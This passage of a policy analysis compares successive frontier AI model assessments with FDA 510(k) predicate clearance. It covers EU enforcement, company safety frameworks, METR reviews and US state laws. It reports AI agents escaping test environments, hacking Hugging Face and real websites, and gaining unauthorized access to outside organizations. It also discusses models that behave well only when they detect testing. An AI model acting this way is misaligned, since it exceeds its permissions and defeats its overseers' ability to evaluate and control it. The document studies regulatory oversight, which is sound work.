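### Use and enforcement so far

It is hard to tell how often companies use Appendix 2, because they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies. They have at least had reason to plan for it, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe or safer models in its template for the safety frameworks that signatories must write (METR, 2025).

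The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty companies received them, and the questions covered safety and copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

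Safety had become urgent that summer after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had said in September that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases.

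The incidents also show how much Appendix 2 depends on what companies disclose. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. If a model with such a record were serving as a safe reference for cyberattacks, its maker would have to reconsider every model that relied on it, and the AI Office could check this only if it knew which models those were. The Model Reports should contain that information, so the AI Office could keep a register of references and the models that cite them. FDA's data systems could not provide such a register for predicates in 2011.

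## Successive frontier models in the United States

No American agency has to clear a frontier model before its developer releases it. The developer decides, under a policy it wrote and can change, whether a new model is close enough to an older one to need little fresh assessment.

### When a new model gets a new assessment

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.

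Suppose Anthropic has analyzed model A and then releases model B, which is slightly better, without a new analysis. When it releases model C, it has to compare C with A, because it never analyzed B. Small increases therefore add up until they trigger an analysis. Section 510(k) lacks this protection, since B could have served as the predicate for C.

The policy gives no figure for "significantly", but a 2024 version did. It required Anthropic to do a full assessment once a model had improved by about as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training computation, or once six months of further refinement had accumulated since the last assessment.

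Without a figure, much depends on what the company measures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model called Model 2. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts that at about a month of progress. But the two models differed more on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

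The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It covers minor updates, and smaller models trained on a larger model's answers, only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. It also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them download it, if the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for an assessment when a new frontier model is first released. Later versions of the model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. All three companies decide for themselves which changes are significant, much as a device company decides whether a modification needs a new 510(k).

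The frameworks also set thresholds that apply no matter how closely a model resembles its predecessor. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). By contrast, a device as dangerous as its predicate can pass the equivalence test.

### Comparison with rivals' models

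Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic may now defend a release partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it has to explain in a report how its models compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company can declare the industry's risk unacceptable and still release a model. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax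 its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change.

The reasoning is sound for a single release. A criminal who can already use one model to plan a cyberattack gains little from a second that is no better. But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can rise substantially. If each new release adds 10% to the existing risk, the total more than doubles after eight releases. Reporting the absolute risk, as Anthropic has promised to do, would make the increase visible but would not stop it.

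### From Opus 4 to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models came closest to citing a predicate. Anthropic (2025) based its argument about the risk mainly on evidence about Claude Opus 4 and listed the conditions under which the same argument would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. In its review, METR (2025) gives the report's central conclusion as a "very low but not negligible" risk.

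Two of the three later models failed the conditions, so meeting them was not automatic. A reference model can also go out of date quickly. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so the argument covered Anthropic's newest models for only about four months. Anthropic published the pilot report in October, after that period had ended.

By August 2026, similarity to earlier models was one part of a longer argument. Anthropic wanted to show that its models were very unlikely to have a severe fault that no one had found and that would make them act against their developers' intentions in a wide range of situations. It gave four reasons:

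1. Its experience with earlier models suggested that such a fault was unlikely.
2. Its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behavior suggested that it was somewhat unlikely.
3. The processes it had actually used to train these models were somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
4. Its tests of the models' behavior made it unlikely.

The last two reasons concern the new models themselves, so Anthropic offered more than a comparison. But the first and fourth may share a weakness. If models behave well only when they can tell they are being tested, the tests could have missed the same fault in both the earlier models and the new ones. If the tests always miss that fault, more clean results add no reassurance. Anthropic lists this problem among its report's limitations, along with the possibility that a model's relevant traits "might change suddenly with scale."

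A good record also counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed problems. Mowshowitz accepts that a pervasive fault would probably have become apparent, but he doubts that Anthropic's monitoring is good enough to support the argument. He writes that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic learned of this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

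Because of what those incidents revealed, Anthropic rated the next model's risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior as "low rather than very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.) By contrast, when a company recalls a medical device, later devices that cited it normally keep their clearances.

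Anthropic reused safeguards more readily than findings. It ran new tests of Fable 5.1's knowledge of biological weapons and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It then released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This is reasonable if the model cannot replace those experts, but if it can, Anthropic has released a more dangerous model with safeguards carried over from the earlier one.

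### What METR made of the argument

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

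If an older model was safe because it could not do much harm, its record is little evidence that a successor that can do more will be safe. Limited ability may be protecting people from today's models, as hardware protected patients from the Therac-20's faulty software, and developers are working to make models more capable.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

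The choice of baseline matters here, as it does in a chain of predicate devices. In its September system card, Anthropic took some comfort from the new model speeding up its research in line with current trends. But if AI is already making the trend steeper, a model can stay on the trend while progress keeps accelerating. Anthropic's policy handles this better because it measures the pace of progress against a fixed baseline, the fastest sustained pace the company saw before AI contributed much to the work.

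These reviews are the closest the United States has to an outside check on such arguments, and their terms have varied. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR saw extensive internal data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model above its threshold for automated research and omits information a reader would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

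METR (2026) prefers to assess a whole company at intervals rather than each model when it is released. This would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, such as Model 2.

### What the law requires

Federal law does not require a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a federal testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to "major new models" before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and the institute cannot block a release.

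The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. An auditor who checks a company's controls does not necessarily check whether a particular model is as safe as the last one.

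California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not reduce these duties for a model that resembles an earlier one, so it has no equivalent of a predicate or of Europe's safe reference model.

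The law requires a comparison with an earlier model through the words "substantially modified", which it does not define. Each large developer has to explain in its own published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that improves a model a little every month may never find a substantial change if it compares each version with the previous month's, but it will find one before long if it compares each with the last version it reported on. The law leaves this choice to the company, but outsiders can see which method it has chosen because the framework is public.

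New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires reports on new and substantially modified models. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

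### What writers on AI take from FDA

Several writers have proposed that a government agency approve frontier models, and most have had drugs in mind rather than devices. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of FDA's drug regulation, examined approval regulation, in which the government licenses a product partly on the basis of required experiments. They think a simple copy of this system would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, no one can list the possible harms in advance, the harms may spread from one person to another, and many companies contribute to the finished system. They hope that better testing methods and experience with other rules will ease some of these difficulties.

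Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more optimistic and takes most of his design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a certain size. During each model's training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed these tests, and only under the conditions the regulator had set. Salvador admits that no one yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them.

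Salvador mentions medical devices in passing, as products that FDA approves "to great success". That is true of the few dozen devices a year that go through premarket approval, but FDA clears thousands more by comparing them with earlier devices. Aviation also has a comparative route. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a changed version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. A new flight-control function then contributed to two crashes abroad that killed 346 people. His figure of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 excludes those crashes. An approval system for AI would probably also need a rule for modified products, and a weak rule could undo much of what approving new models had achieved.

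The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also draws mainly on drugs and takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. The institute thinks FDA's methods fit finished applications much better than the general models behind them, because a regulator can test whether an application does what its maker claims. It suggests that the rules that protect the financial system from collapse may be a better guide for general models. It also values FDA's power to make companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

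AI Now points out that the FDA has the most power before a product goes on sale and loses much of it afterward. The history of vaginal mesh supports this. The institute also thinks regulators should ask whether an AI product works, as well as whether it is safe. The 510(k) comparison did not address whether mesh worked.

The institute quotes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for stagnation. Rogers found that innovation rose when FDA moved some types of device from approval to clearance. This gives the critics some support, but those devices were relatively low-risk.

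None of these proposals is based on 510(k). That is a gap, because a regulator that approved one frontier model would soon have to decide how to handle the next version.

### Where the analogy holds

Frontier models resemble devices in how often they change. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 within months, and an agency that repeated every test for every version would waste much of its effort. This favors some form of comparison with earlier versions. But a regulator would receive far fewer filings for models than FDA does for devices, and the volume of device filings did much to keep 510(k) in place. If ten developers each released six significant versions a year, the regulator would have 60 to review, slightly fewer than the 68 devices FDA authorized in 2025 through De Novo classification and original premarket approval.

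If each review took 1,200 hours, as FDA once reported for a premarket approval, 60 reviews would occupy about 35 people full time for a year, roughly the size of the EU's evaluation unit. Reviewing a frontier model might well take longer, and people who can do it are scarce and expensive. But a staff shortage is a much weaker reason for a shortcut here than it was for FDA, which received 4,151 notifications in a year. It would better justify exempting small models than approving large ones with little scrutiny.

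People also rely on the AI models already on sale, as patients relied on devices in 1976. That argues for a transition period in which existing models can stay in use, but not for permanent grandfathering. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw or repair it in a day, whereas surgeons cannot easily remove hip implants from thousands of patients. No one can recall a model that people have downloaded, however, so clearing one on the mistaken judgment that it resembles a safe predecessor cannot be undone.

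### Where it breaks down

The equivalence test begins with intended use, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. A regulator could define it as "answering questions and carrying out tasks", but then every model would have the same intended use. Even FDA's definition for surgical mesh, supporting weak tissue, was broad enough to cover a new operation in a different part of the body. This problem weakens any general finding that one model is as safe as another, but it matters less for a narrower comparison, such as whether a new model gives more help with biological weapons than the last one did.

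A more basic difference is that developers release new frontier models because the models can do more, whereas a hip implant can be equivalent to its predecessor and still sell. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. On their mostly software-related tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples in six months, the longest gap that Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. Comparison can therefore justify lighter review for a smaller or weaker model, as it does in Europe, but not for releases that extend what AI can do. Kinniment and colleagues also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so even a claim that two models are equally capable needs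 a wide margin.

Because models replace one another so quickly, the older one has little time to build up a record. The median predicate in Shapiro's sample of device clearances was 53 months old, while Opus 4 had been on sale for about four months when Sonnet 4.5 appeared. Heavy use partly makes up for this, because millions of people can expose a common fault in a few weeks, but it helps much less with rare disasters. Six months without a catastrophe is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one every two months. Only other evidence could show that the danger is far lower.

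An AI model may also harm people who never chose to use it. Unlike a patient with a faulty implant, the victim of a cyberattack planned with an AI model did not stand to benefit from the product, had no doctor who might notice the problem, and might never learn which model the attacker used. That makes a lawsuit harder to bring, and the threat of lawsuits is one of the better arguments for light review of devices. Customer satisfaction is also poor evidence of safety when the people harmed may not be customers. A developer that wants to rely on an earlier model's record would need to know how that model affected outsiders, which the developer's usage logs may not show.
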